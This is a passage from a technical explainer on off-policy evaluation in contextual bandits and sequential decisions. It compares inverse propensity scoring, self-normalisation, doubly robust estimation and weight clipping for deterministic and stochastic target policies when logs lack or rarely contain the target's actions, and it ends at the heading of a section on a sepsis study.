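# Off-policy evaluation of deterministic and stochastic policies when the log does not cover the target's actions

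## How a log from one policy is used to value another

Off-policy evaluation is a family of statistical methods that use records of one decision rule's choices to estimate how well another rule would perform. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing actions to earn reward, call a decision rule a policy. The logging policy (or behaviour policy) chose the recorded actions, and the target policy (or evaluation policy) is the one being evaluated. The records do not show what would have happened where the target policy would have acted differently. How much this limits the evaluation depends on how often the logging policy took the target policy's actions. If the target policy always takes the same action in a given situation, its evaluation there depends entirely on records of that action.

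Running a new policy to see how well it performs is often expensive or dangerous. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) lists robotics, education and health care as fields where collecting new data is expensive, and driving and health care as fields where it is dangerous. In health care, for example, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, used the records of 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals to study a learned rule for when to start vasopressin, a drug that raises blood pressure. The projected benefit was large, with an odds ratio for death of 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91), according to the summary in *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians. Off-policy evaluation has to determine whether such a projection is believable.

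In other applications, the stakes are lower and the decisions far more numerous. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) describes a streaming platform that keeps revising its home-page recommendations and screens candidate systems on old data before testing any of them live. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (Li, 2026) considers a marketing team with a fixed budget that wants to send a retention offer to the 20% of customers most likely to respond. The team wants to know what that rule would earn before spending the money.

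### One decision, one reward

Take a single decision. A situation x comes up: a patient's chart, say, or a visitor's browsing history. The logging policy picks an action a, and a reward r follows. The record contains x, a and r, and in a well-kept log it also contains the propensity, which is the probability with which the logging policy chose the recorded action. Then the next situation comes up, unaffected by the last action. Machine-learning papers call this set-up a contextual bandit. (Treatments that unfold over days break the "unaffected" part, and sequences of decisions need their own account.)

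The log records a reward only for the chosen action. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a website that has data on whether a visitor clicked on the advertisement it showed, but none on how that visitor would have responded to the others.

Write π_b(a | x) for the probability that the logging policy takes action a in situation x, π(a | x) for the same probability under the target policy, and μ(x, a) for the true mean reward of action a in situation x. The value of the target policy is the mean reward it would earn:

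V(π) = E_x [ Σ_a π(a | x) μ(x, a) ]

The inner sum averages over the actions the policy might take in a situation, and E_x averages over the situations that come up.

Suppose a log holds 1,000 records, all from the same situation, in which four actions are possible and each reward is either 0 or 1.

| Action | Propensity | Expected number of records | True mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 700 | 0.4 |
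| B | 0.28 | 280 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.02 | 20 | 0.6 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Nobody doing a real evaluation has the last column. It is there so that the reader can check each estimate against the truth.

The plain average of the 1,000 rewards will be near 0.70 × 0.4 + 0.28 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.432. This is a good estimate of the logging policy's value, but it mixes the actions in the wrong proportions for any other policy, and a longer log does not correct those proportions.

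The formula for V(π) also assumes that the mean reward depends on the situation and the action, and that it will be the same after deployment as it was in the log. Douglas and colleagues find this reasonable for a home page with a single recommendation slot, but warn that it may fail for feeds with several slots or for social platforms, where users affect one another. Hidden causes can also bias the estimate. If doctors gave a drug mostly to patients who looked worse than their charts suggest, the drug will look worse in the records than it is, and propensities computed from the charts cannot correct this. This problem does not arise when a computer draws its actions at random using only what it records. But one-off promotions and human operators who overrule the system can affect even automated logs, as Wang mentions in the lecture slides *Off-policy Learning in Theory and in the Wild*.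 The calculations that follow assume a log without these problems.

### Policies that randomise and policies that do not

A deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given situation, so π(a | x) equals 1 for that action and 0 for the rest. A stochastic policy draws its action from a probability distribution that depends on the situation. In the example, "always B" is deterministic and the logging policy is stochastic.

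The most common way to build a stochastic policy is to give each action a score s(x, a), usually a prediction of its reward, and to turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

π(a | x) = exp(s(x, a) / τ) / Σ_a' exp(s(x, a') / τ)

The positive number τ is the temperature. Murphy (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, that the policy approaches the greedy one, which always takes the highest-scoring action, as τ approaches 0, and that the probabilities even out as τ grows. For two actions with scores 4 and 6, the higher-scoring action gets probability 0.98 at τ = 0.5, 0.88 at τ = 1, and 0.55 at τ = 10. Every action has a nonzero probability at any positive temperature.

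Earning as much reward as possible does not require randomising. In any one situation x, a policy's value is Σ_a π(a | x) μ(x, a), a weighted average of the actions' mean rewards, which cannot exceed the largest of them. Putting all the probability on the best action therefore does at least as well as any mixture. In the running example, every policy has a value between 0.4 and 0.6, and only "always C" reaches 0.6. When actions tie for best, more than one policy is optimal. If C were withdrawn, B and D would tie for best at 0.5, and "always B", "always D" and every mixture of the two would be optimal. Murphy notes that any finite Markov decision process (the standard model of sequential choice, in which actions change the next situation) also has at least one deterministic optimal policy.

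This argument is limited because it assumes that the mean rewards are known and that only the expected reward of the current decision matters. A company has a reason to randomise if it wants to keep learning about its catalogue or to give its users variety. For this reason, Douglas and colleagues say that recommender systems rarely use deterministic policies in practice. Li says that in budgeted targeting the deployable rule is deterministic, since it ranks the customers and treats those at the top until the money runs out. Both are probably right about their own fields. But deterministic targets also appear well beyond marketing, because the simplest way to get a policy from a reward model is to choose the action with the highest predicted reward. This produces a deterministic policy whether or not the predictions are accurate.

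### Reweighting the log

The running example's log contains the right rewards in the wrong proportions. Inverse propensity scoring, or IPS, repairs the proportions. Start from the target's value in one situation, and multiply and divide each term by the propensity:

Σ_a π(a | x) μ(x, a) = Σ_a π_b(a | x) × [π(a | x) / π_b(a | x)] × μ(x, a)

The left side is an average over the target's actions, which nobody observed. The right side is an average over the logging policy's actions, and the log is a sample of exactly those. The ratio in square brackets is the importance weight. Writing w_i = π(a_i | x_i) / π_b(a_i | x_i) for the weight of record i, the estimate from n records is

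V_IPS = (1/n) Σ_i w_i r_i

Each logged reward is weighted by how often the target policy takes the logged action relative to the logging policy. The weight is two if the target takes the action twice as often, and zero if the target never takes it. *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (Wang, Agarwal and Dudík, 2016) credits this idea to a 1952 paper by the statisticians Horvitz and Thompson.

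The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many hypothetical logs equals V(π), so long as one condition holds. The proof takes three lines. Let S be the support of the logging policy in situation x, the set of actions to which it gives positive probability. Only actions in S can appear in a record, so the expected value of one weighted reward is

E[w r | x] = Σ_{a in S} π_b(a | x) × [π(a | x) / π_b(a | x)] × μ(x, a)

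= Σ_{a in S} π(a | x) μ(x, a)

= Σ_a π(a | x) μ(x, a), provided that π(a | x) = 0 for every action outside S.

Averaging over situations gives V(π). Each of the n weighted rewards has this expectation, and so does their mean.

The last line requires every action that the target might take to have positive propensity, but it requires nothing of the other actions. Douglas and colleagues call this condition weak overlap, in contrast to strong overlap, which requires the logging policy to give every action positive probability. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) call it "full support" in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, but despite the name, their definition also covers only the actions that the target may take.

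The log in the running example has no records of D, so it fails strong overlap. This does not affect the target "always B", whose value is 0.5 whether D's mean reward is 0 or 1. The value of a softmax target over all four actions does depend on D's mean reward, because the target gives D some probability at every temperature. Sachdeva and colleagues note more generally that softmax policies need a logging policy that gives every action a nonzero probability in every situation. Li notes that determinism does not by itself violate the support condition, and a deterministic target needs the log to cover fewer actions than a softmax target does.

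Determinism does change the weights. For a deterministic target, a record has weight 1 divided by its propensity if the logging policy took the target's action, and weight 0 otherwise. Only the matching records contribute to the estimate, so records of other actions do not reduce the influence of an extreme weight.

IPS needs the propensities but not a model of the rewards. When software chooses the actions, engineers can store the propensities in the log. Dudík and colleagues observe that in advertising and web search the owner of the system usually knows the logging policy well, and sometimes exactly, which makes IPS less prone to bias than methods that have to predict rewards. Doctors don't record the probability that they would have prescribed a different treatment, so an analyst using a hospital database has to estimate the propensities.

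### The easy case: "always B"

If the target policy is "always B", about 280 of the 1,000 records match it. Each matching record has weight 1 / 0.28 = 3.57, and the other 720 or so have weight 0. About half of the matching records have reward 1, so the estimate is about 140 × 3.57 / 1,000 = 0.5, which is correct.

The precision follows from a variance formula that Douglas and colleagues give for 0/1 rewards. With one situation and every target action supported, it reads

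Var(V_IPS) = (1/n) × [ Σ_a π(a)² μ(a) / π_b(a) − V(π)² ]

For "always B" the bracket is 0.5 / 0.28 − 0.25 = 1.536. Dividing by 1,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.039.

A live test that served B to 1,000 visitors would have a standard error of 0.016, and a live test with only about 163 visitors would match the precision of the IPS estimate. The 280 matching records give no more precision than 163 live ones because IPS divides by the expected number of matches. The actual number varies from log to log, with a standard deviation of about 14. Suppose the log contains 294 records of B and exactly half of them, 147, have reward 1. Their average reward is 0.5, but IPS gives 147 × 3.57 / 1,000 = 0.525 because it divides the total reward by the expected 280 matches instead of the actual 294.

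The fix is to divide by the sum of the weights in place of the number of records. This is self-normalised IPS:

V_SN = Σ_i w_i r_i / Σ_i w_i

When the support condition holds, the weights have an expected value of 1, so the two denominators are nearly equal in a long log. The self-normalised estimate typically has lower variance than IPS, but it has a small bias that vanishes as the log grows. For a deterministic target in a single situation, it reduces to the mean reward of the matching records, and its standard error for "always B" is √(0.25 / 280), or 0.030. If both estimates are 0.5, the usual 95% interval is 0.42 to 0.58 with IPS and 0.44 to 0.56 with self-normalisation. Only the self-normalised interval excludes the logging policy's own value, 0.432, so the choice of estimator can change whether the target appears better than the logging policy.

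Self-normalising is not always the best that one can do. Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, study an estimator that subtracts a constant β from every reward before weighting and adds it back afterwards:

V_β = β + (1/n) Σ_i w_i (r_i − β)

This estimator is unbiased for any β fixed in advance. In large samples, the best β provably gives a mean squared error no larger than that of self-normalised IPS, and a strictly smaller one unless the best β equals V(π). The best β does equal V(π) in the running example, as it does for any deterministic target in a single situation, so it gives no improvement over self-normalised IPS there. An improvement is possible when the log covers many situations whose propensities and rewards differ.

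### Adding a model of the rewards

The other route to a value is to predict the missing rewards. The direct method fits a model r̂(x, a) of the mean reward to the log, and then averages its predictions for the target's actions:

V_DM = (1/n) Σ_i Σ_a π(a | x_i) r̂(x_i, a)

The direct method estimates the target's value from a reward model fitted to the log. It uses no importance weights, so its variance is usually low, and its errors come from the model's errors on the actions that the target takes. Dudík and colleagues point out that analysts usually fit this model without reference to the target, so it may be most accurate for actions that the target never takes.

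The doubly robust estimator starts from the direct method and uses the matching records to correct it:

V_DR = (1/n) Σ_i [ Σ_a π(a | x_i) r̂(x_i, a) + w_i (r_i − r̂(x_i, a_i)) ]

Under the support condition it is unbiased if either the propensities or the reward model is right, which is where the name comes from.

Suppose that a poor model predicts a reward of 0.7 for action B. The direct method's estimate for "always B" is then 0.7. In the 280 matching records, the rewards are on average 0.2 below the prediction, so the correction is 280 × 3.57 × (−0.2) / 1,000 = −0.2, and the doubly robust estimate is 0.5. Its standard error is 0.032, compared with 0.039 for plain IPS. Even this poor model gives a lower standard error because plain IPS is a doubly robust estimator whose model predicts a reward of 0 for everything, which is usually a worse guess than 0.7.

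If a model predicts the observed mean of the B records, there is no average error to correct, so the direct method, the doubly robust estimator and self-normalised IPS all give the same number. The choice of method hardly matters when there is one situation and plenty of matching records. It matters when a log covers thousands of situations, few of which recur, because the model must then apply what it learned in one situation to another.

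Wang presents a lower bound, from joint work with Agarwal and Dudík, on the worst-case error of any estimator when the situations are varied and the analyst assumes nothing about the mean rewards beyond their range. IPS attains that bound up to a constant factor. A reward model can therefore improve substantially on IPS only by using knowledge about the rewards, such as that similar patients respond similarly. The bound also grows with the average squared importance weight. That average is only 3.57 for "always B", which is why the estimates in this example have worked well. It is 50 for "always C", and for "always D" the weight is undefined.

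## Single decisions: actions the log lacks and actions it rarely contains

Evaluating "always C" and evaluating "always D" are different problems. The logging policy chooses C about 2% of the time, so estimates for "always C" have high variance, meaning that they scatter widely around the right value from one log to the next. A long enough log will still give a precise value. The policy never chooses D, so estimates for "always D" are biased. They centre on a wrong value, and more data from this policy does not correct them.

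### Actions the log lacks

If the target is "always D", no record matches, so all 1,000 importance weights are 0 and the IPS estimate is 0. Analysts usually compute the standard error from the spread of the weighted rewards, which are all 0, so it is 0 too. D's mean reward therefore appears to be exactly 0, when it is really 0.5. Self-normalised IPS gives 0/0, which is harder to overlook. The doubly robust estimator gives whatever its reward model predicts for D, because the log has no rewards for D to correct the prediction.

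No estimator can do better from the records alone. If D's mean reward were 0.9 and everything else were the same, the logging policy would still produce the same kind of log, because it never takes D. No calculation on the log could distinguish the two cases. *DOLCE* (Tamano, 2025) describes the rewards of such actions as "not identified from the logs". Any conclusion about D has to come from an assumption, such as that D resembles B.

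Gaps like this are common. Tamano mentions clinical guidelines that rule out a treatment for some patients, and advertising systems that show certain advertisements only when set criteria are met. Sachdeva and colleagues observe that in a large film or music catalogue, the logging policy may give positive probability to only a small percentage of the items. *Offline Contextual Bandits in the Presence of New Actions* (2026) calls an action "deficient" if it has zero propensity in at least some situations. A new product is the extreme case, with zero propensity in every situation. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) notes that existing methods cannot evaluate new actions because the historical data contain no rewards for them.

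Whether an estimate of 0 looks good or bad depends on how the analyst codes the rewards. Suppose the analyst records a failure as −1 and a success as 0, instead of 0 and 1. The true mean rewards of A, B, C and D are now −0.6, −0.5, −0.4 and −0.5. In a long log, the IPS estimate for "always C" will be close to the true value of −0.4. The estimate for "always D" is still 0, which is now the highest possible score. An analyst who ranks the four policies by their estimates would put "always D" last under the old coding, but would put it first and deploy it under the new one.

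Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, trace this to a general defect of IPS. Adding a constant to every reward changes a policy's true value by that constant, but it need not change the IPS estimate by the same amount. The difference is usually small when the log covers the target's actions well. For "always D", the difference is the full constant because the estimate does not change at all.

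### How large the bias can be

Sachdeva and colleagues give a formula for the bias. Let U(x) be the set of unsupported actions in situation x. The expected IPS estimate includes only the supported actions, so it leaves out whatever the target would earn from the others:

E[V_IPS] − V(π) = −E_x [ Σ_{a in U(x)} π(a | x) μ(x, a) ]

The number of records does not appear on the right-hand side, so a longer log does not help. In effect, IPS gives every unsupported action a reward of 0. This makes the estimate too low on average if those actions earn positive rewards, and too high if they earn negative ones. For "always D", the bias is −0.5 under the first coding and +0.5 under the second.

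The formula contains the unknown rewards μ(x, a), so nobody can compute the bias from the log. It is possible to work out how much of the target's behaviour the log leaves uncovered. Sachdeva and colleagues define the support divergence as the average probability that the target policy places on unsupported actions:

δ(π) = E_x [ Σ_{a in U(x)} π(a | x) ]

For a deterministic target, support divergence is the share of situations in which the log does not support the target's action. If a shop's new rule would show a newly launched product to 10% of visitors and a product with plenty of records to everyone else, its support divergence is 0.1. With rewards between 0 and 1, the rule's value could then be anywhere in a range 0.1 wide, even with an unlimited log. That uncertainty may be tolerable for a rough estimate of the rule's value, but it is a serious problem if the expected improvement is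 0.02.

The danger is greater when an analyst searches through many candidate policies for the one with the best estimate. Sachdeva and colleagues prove a worst-case theorem about this. Take any set of candidates that includes the logging policy, and let δ* be the largest support divergence among them. For some assignment of rewards between r_min and r_max, a search by IPS can select a policy whose value is below that of the best candidate by at least

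(r_max − r_min) × δ*

even with unlimited data. If "always D" is among the candidates in the running example, then δ* = 1 and the possible loss is the entire range of rewards.

The proof constructs the unfavourable rewards. It first takes the case where rewards are never negative, and assigns r_min to every supported action and r_max to every unsupported one. A candidate's expected IPS estimate is then r_min × (1 − δ(π)), which is at most r_min. The logging policy reaches that maximum, so the search may select it, and its true value is r_min. The candidate with the largest support divergence, δ*, has a true value of r_max × δ* + r_min × (1 − δ*), which is higher by (r_max − r_min) × δ*.

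This construction fails when r_min is negative, although Sachdeva and colleagues do not restrict the theorem to non-negative rewards. If rewards are never positive, swapping the two values fixes it, so that supported actions earn r_max and unsupported ones earn r_min. The expected estimate is then r_max × (1 − δ(π)). Since r_max is zero or negative, the candidate with the largest support divergence gets the highest estimate, or ties for it. Its true value is below the logging policy's by the same (r_max − r_min) × δ*.

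The two versions describe different mistakes that occur when the log does not cover a policy. With non-negative rewards, the search misses a good policy, and with rewards of zero or less, it picks a bad one. Missing a good policy leaves the company or hospital roughly where it was, but deploying a bad one does harm.

Sachdeva and colleagues illustrate the harmful mistake with rewards between −1 and 0. A good policy is worth −0.1 and a bad one −0.7. Suppose that the log covers the good policy fully, that the bad policy puts 0.6 of its probability on unsupported actions, and that those actions always earn −1. IPS omits the −0.6 that these actions contribute to the bad policy's value, so the bad policy's expected estimate is −0.7 + 0.6 = −0.1, the same as the good policy's. With any more probability on such actions, the bad policy would have the higher expected estimate, and more data would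 make IPS more likely to select it.

The same paper also reports experiments. Sachdeva and colleagues built logs from a set of labelled images and a set of credit-card records, and created gaps by setting every propensity below 0.01 to zero. This kept the importance weights moderate, so that variance would not obscure the effect of the gaps. The policies that they trained with IPS got worse as the share of unsupported actions rose. When they moved the rewards from the range 0 to 1 down to the range −1 to 0, the damage was much greater. (They go on to compare several remedies, including a limit on how much probability a learned policy may place on unsupported actions.)

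### What the average weight reveals

There is a simple way to estimate the support divergence from the logged propensities. In any situation x, the expected importance weight is

E[w | x] = Σ_{a not in U(x)} π_b(a | x) × [π(a | x) / π_b(a | x)] = Σ_{a not in U(x)} π(a | x)

which is the probability that the target takes a supported action. Averaging over situations gives the identity that Sachdeva and colleagues prove:

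E[average weight] = 1 − δ(π)

The expected average weight is 1 for "always B", 0 for "always D", and 0.1 for a target that takes C with probability 0.1 and D with probability 0.9. An average weight far below 1 in a long log is therefore a sign that the target often acts where the log has no support.

The average weight can be misleading in a short log. For "always C", it has an expected value of 1 and, over 1,000 records, a standard deviation of √(49 / 1,000), or about 0.22. A log with 15 records of C instead of the expected 20 is not unusual, and its average weight is 15 × 50 / 1,000 = 0.75. A target with a support divergence of 0.25 would produce the same figure on average. Estimating the average weight for "always C" to within 0.05 with 95% confidence would take about 75,000 records. Sachdeva and colleagues give a guarantee that holds for any target, but it requires about 1.8 million records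 for the same accuracy when the smallest propensity is 0.02. If the system stored the probabilities of all the actions, not only the chosen ones, the analyst can look for zeros directly.

### Actions the log rarely contains

"Always C" meets the support condition, so its IPS estimate is unbiased. To see how precise it is, write q(x) for the propensity of the target's action in situation x. The weight is 1/q(x) with probability q(x), and 0 otherwise, so the average squared weight is

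E[w² | x] = q(x) × 1/q(x)² = 1/q(x)

which grows without limit as the propensity approaches 0. With rewards of 0 or 1, the reward equals its own square, and the variance of the estimate is

Var(V_IPS) = (1/n) × ( E_x [ μ(x, a*(x)) / q(x) ] − V(π)² )

where a*(x) is the action that the target takes. For "always C" the bracket is 0.6 / 0.02 − 0.36 = 29.64. Dividing by 1,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.17. A live test of C on just eight visitors would be about as precise.

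The effective sample size expresses the same problem as a number of records. Kish's formula is

ESS = (Σ_i w_i)² / Σ_i w_i²

In a large log that supports all the target's actions, the sum of the weights is close to n and the sum of the squared weights is close to n × E_x[1/q(x)]. The ratio is therefore close to

ESS ≈ n / E_x[ 1/q(x) ]

or the number of records divided by the mean of 1/propensity for the target's action. Li derives this limit for deterministic targets. According to *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018), the effective sample size is roughly the number of records collected under the target policy itself that would give the same variance as the self-normalised estimate. For "always C" it is 1,000 / 50 = 20.

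| Target | Weight of a matching record | Effective sample size | Standard error, IPS | Standard error, self-normalised IPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1.43 | 700 | 0.020 | 0.019 |
| Always B | 3.57 | 280 | 0.039 | 0.030 |
| Always C | 50 | 20 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Always D | undefined | undefined | appears to be 0 | undefined |

In this example the effective sample size is the expected number of matching records. With many situations it can be much smaller, because the mean of 1/propensity depends heavily on the situations where the propensity is lowest. Suppose the target's action has a propensity of 0.5 in half of the situations and 0.02 in the other half. About 260 of 1,000 records will match, but the mean of 1/propensity is (2 + 50) / 2 = 26, so the effective sample size is only 38. Matching records from the first half cannot make up for the shortage in the second, where the target's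 rewards may be quite different.

Real systems can be much worse. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (Karampatziakis, Kochman and colleagues, 2019) describes work on Microsoft's support chatbot, one component of which explored by the ε-greedy method, picking an action at random with probability ε and the preferred action otherwise. The paper calculates that with 20 actions and ε = 0.1, a new policy that agrees with the logging policy half of the time has an effective sample size of 1% of the log. The formula gives the same result for a deterministic target. The preferred action has a propensity of 0.905 and each of the others has 0.005, so the mean of 1/propensity is 0.5 / 0.905 + 0.5 / 0.005, or about 100.6, and a log of 100,000 conversations has an effective sample size of about 1,000.

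Companies have a reason to keep these propensities low. According to *Double Clipping* (2023), a lot of randomisation makes the service worse for users, but using only a little produces tiny propensities and occasional huge weights.

### What an unlucky log looks like

The standard error of 0.17 doesn't show how misleading an estimate for "always C" can be. Each record of C with a reward of 1 adds 50 / 1,000 = 0.05 to the estimate, and a log contains about 12 such records on average. About 1% of logs contain more than 20, which puts the estimate above 1, although no policy can earn more than 1 per decision. If a log contains only six, the estimate is 0.30 and the usual 95% interval is 0.06 to 0.54, which excludes the true value of 0.6. The interval is too narrow because it is computed from the same few records, so a log with few successes gives both a low estimate and a small estimated standard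 error.

With 100 records instead of 1,000, the expected number of matches is two, and the chance of none is 0.98^100, or 13%. With no matches, "always C" and "always D" both get an IPS estimate of 0, an apparent standard error of 0 and a self-normalised estimate of 0/0. The analyst can tell them apart only by knowing the logging policy. C has a propensity of 0.02, so collecting more records will help. With 1,000 records, the chance of no match is about two in a billion. About 19,300 records would make the IPS estimate for "always C" as precise as the estimate for "always B" is with 1,000.

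Searching through many deterministic policies can reproduce the problem with D even where every action has support. Swaminathan and Joachims give an example, restated here in terms of rewards. There are k situations and k actions, and the logging policy picks among the actions uniformly. In each situation one action earns 2 and the others earn 1. Suppose k is large and the log is so short that no situation occurs twice. A policy that repeats every logged action has a weight of k on every record, so its estimate is at least k. With 100 actions, the estimate is at least 100, although the best possible reward is 2. If we subtract 2 from every reward, the best action earns 0 and the others earn −1. A policy that avoids every logged action then has a weight of 0 on every record, so its estimate is 0, the same as a perfect policy's. Swaminathan and Joachims call this propensity overfitting. More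 data fixes it in this example, but only once the log is long relative to the number of situations and actions.

More data can also improve the estimate more slowly than usual. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* notes that the variance of importance-weighted estimates can be infinite. For a deterministic target, this happens if, for example, the propensity q(x) is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across situations and the mean rewards do not vanish where q(x) is small. IPS is unbiased because the propensity is positive in practically every situation, but its variance is infinite because the mean of 1/q(x) is infinite. The estimate still approaches the truth as the log grows, but the ordinary standard error can't be used to judge how close it is.

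A better estimator cannot remove the basic cost. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Off-Policy Evaluation for Multi-Armed Bandits*, study the problem with a single situation, a known logging policy and bounded rewards. They find the smallest worst-case error that any estimator can achieve, up to a constant factor. An estimator can use the records of an action and accept the variance, or ignore them and accept the bias. For a deterministic target whose action has propensity q and whose rewards lie between 0 and 1, their result says that the best achievable mean squared error is of the order of

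min( 1, 1 / (n × q) )

For "always C" with 1,000 records, 1 / (n × q) is 1/20 and falls as n grows. For "always D", the propensity is 0 and the bound stays at 1.

### Clipping the weights

Many analysts respond to extreme weights by capping them. Clipped IPS replaces each weight by a chosen maximum M if it is larger:

V_clip = (1/n) Σ_i min(w_i, M) r_i

A lower cap on the weights reduces the variance and increases the bias. When the extreme weights come from a small part of the data, the drop in variance can far outweigh the added bias. Suppose the target's action has a propensity of 0.5 in 95% of situations and 0.002 in the other 5%, with a mean reward of 0.5 in both. With 1,000 records, plain IPS has a standard error of 0.115. Clipping the weights at 10 removes nearly all of the rare situations' contribution, which makes the estimate too low by about 0.025 but reduces the standard error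 to 0.027. The root-mean-square error, which combines bias and standard error, falls from 0.115 to 0.036.

Clipping achieves almost nothing for "always C". Every matching record has the same weight of 50, so a cap of 10 divides the estimate by 5. The estimate will be near 0.12, with a standard error of only 0.034 even though it is about 0.48 too low. The best possible cap, about 46, reduces the typical error only from 0.172 to 0.166, and finding it requires knowing the true value. *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* (2026) chooses the cap by minimising an estimate of the mean squared error. It bounds the effect of the clipping bias by a term proportional to the share of weights above the cap. For "always C", any cap below 50 reduces the weight of every matching record.

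Li tested clipping with deterministic targets on data with simulated outcomes, where the true values were known. Clipping did not help when the propensities were at least 0.02, which kept every weight at or below 50. Li attributes the error in that case to many moderately large weights, whereas a cap reduces only the largest. When Li lowered the minimum propensity to 0.005, clipping reduced the median relative error from 0.111 to 0.090. Both results are consistent with the arithmetic above, in which clipping helps when an otherwise well-covered log has a few extreme weights. Karampatziakis and colleagues call capping a "temporary fix" and think the lasting solution is better exploration by the logging policy.

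Clipping also inherits the dependence on how the analyst codes the rewards. The part of the weight above the cap contributes nothing, just as an unsupported action contributes nothing, so clipping pulls the estimate towards 0 whether 0 is the worst reward or the best. An analyst can at least put a limit on the damage. If rewards lie between 0 and r_max, an inequality in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) shows that the true value exceeds the expected clipped estimate by no less than 0 and no more than

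r_max × (1 − expected clipped weight)

The inequality covers both the weight the analyst clipped and the weight missing from the log. In the example with the rare 5% of situations, it puts the true value between 0.476 and 0.525, before allowing for sampling error. For "always C" with a cap of 10, the limits are 0.12 and 0.92. For "always D" they are 0 and 1, the same limits the analyst had before collecting any data.

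### Dividing by the sum of the weights

Self-normalisation works better than clipping for "always C". The estimate is the average reward of the matching records, so it always lies within the range of the rewards, and its standard error is about 0.11 instead of 0.17. Adding a constant to every reward shifts the estimate by that constant. Swaminathan and Joachims prove that the estimate converges to the true value when the logging policy gives every action a nonzero probability.

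When the log lacks some of the target's actions, self-normalised IPS no longer converges to the true value. For example, if the target plays C with probability 0.1 and D, which the log lacks, with probability 0.9, only the records of C have positive weight. The self-normalised estimate is their average reward, which is close to 0.6 in a long log. The true value is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.51. If D always failed, the true value would be 0.06, but the estimate would still be close to 0.6. Plain IPS gives 0.06 on average in both cases because it assigns unsupported actions a reward of 0. Self-normalised IPS assigns them the average reward the target earns on supported actions.

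That assumption may be more reasonable than 0, but it favours policies that avoid the logged actions. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) points out that when a policy moves its probability away from those actions, the sum of the weights in the denominator shrinks, so the estimate can rise. Searching for the policy with the highest estimate can therefore lead to actions that nobody has tried. For example, a policy that puts a tiny probability on C, the best action in the log, and the rest on D could get an estimate of 0.6.

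### What determinism changes

For a deterministic target, the log has to cover only one action in each situation, which can be an advantage. "Always A" has an effective sample size of 700. The effective sample size is only 164 for a target that chooses evenly among A, B and C, because a third of its choices are C, which is rare in the log.

Determinism, as Li puts it, removes all averaging over actions. The chatbot example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the deterministic target disagrees with the logging policy in half of the situations. In each of those, the estimate depends entirely on a single action with a propensity of 0.005, and a matching record has a weight of 200. Now compare a stochastic target that gives the logging policy's preferred action a probability of 0.5 in every situation and divides the rest evenly among the other 19. It agrees with the logging policy just as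 often, but any record of one of those 19 actions is useful and has a weight of only 5.3. The effective sample size is 34% of the log for the stochastic target and 1% for the deterministic one. The two targets are different policies, though, so their values may differ.

An estimate that averages over many actions can also leave out those the log rarely contains. In their simulations, Ma and colleagues use a target that chooses uniformly among k actions. The logging policy takes √k of these actions with probability 1/k² each, and rewards are 0 or 1 with equal probability. With 100 actions and 150 records, plain IPS has a typical error of about 0.19, nearly all of it due to the ten rare actions. Discarding any records of those ten reduces the typical error to about 0.06, although it makes the estimate too low by 0.05 on average, because the target takes them 10% of the time. If the target took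 only one of those ten actions, discarding that action's records would leave no data for the estimate.

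## Sequences of decisions: why almost no records match a deterministic policy

A record of a series of decisions counts towards evaluating a deterministic target policy only if the logging policy chose the target's action at every step. Even if the two policies agree on most individual decisions, they may almost never agree on a whole series.

### The weight of a whole trajectory

Each record is now a trajectory (s_1, a_1, r_1, ..., s_H, a_H, r_H), where s_t is the state, or situation, at step t, a_t is the action, r_t is the reward, and H is the horizon. Each action can change the states that follow. The value of a policy is its expected total reward, often with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step.

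The importance weight of a trajectory is its probability under the target policy divided by its probability under the logging policy. Both probabilities contain the same factors for how the patient or user responds to each action. These cancel, which leaves a product of one-step weights:

w = [π(a_1 | s_1) / π_b(a_1 | s_1)] × … × [π(a_H | s_H) / π_b(a_H | s_H)]

If the support condition holds, multiplying each trajectory's total reward by w and averaging the results gives an unbiased estimate, as Jiang and Xie (2025) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*. This requires no model of how the states change.

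For a deterministic target, each factor is 1 divided by the propensity if the logged action matches the target's, and 0 otherwise. A single disagreement makes the whole product 0, so only trajectories that match at every step contribute to the estimate. If the logging policy takes the target's action with probability 0.7 at every step, the share of trajectories that match over 13 steps is 0.7^13, or about 1%. A log of 1,000 trajectories will contain about ten of them, each with a weight of about 103.

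| Agreement at each step | Match over 5 steps | Match over 13 steps | Match over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.1% | 0.012% | 0.0001% |
| 0.7 | 17% | 0.97% | 0.08% |
| 0.9 | 59% | 25% | 12% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 51% | 36% |

Jiang and Xie's error bound for this estimator grows in the same way. If no one-step weight exceeds C, the number of trajectories that guarantees a given accuracy is proportional to C^H. With 70% agreement, C is 1.43, so each additional step raises that number by 43%. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018) named this problem the "curse of horizon" in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*.

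The log may not show how bad the problem is. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an attempt to measure the variance from 100,000 simulated trajectories. The true variance rises with the horizon, but the measured value was lower at 64 steps than at 32 because the trajectories responsible for most of the variance were too rare to appear in the simulation.

### The sepsis study

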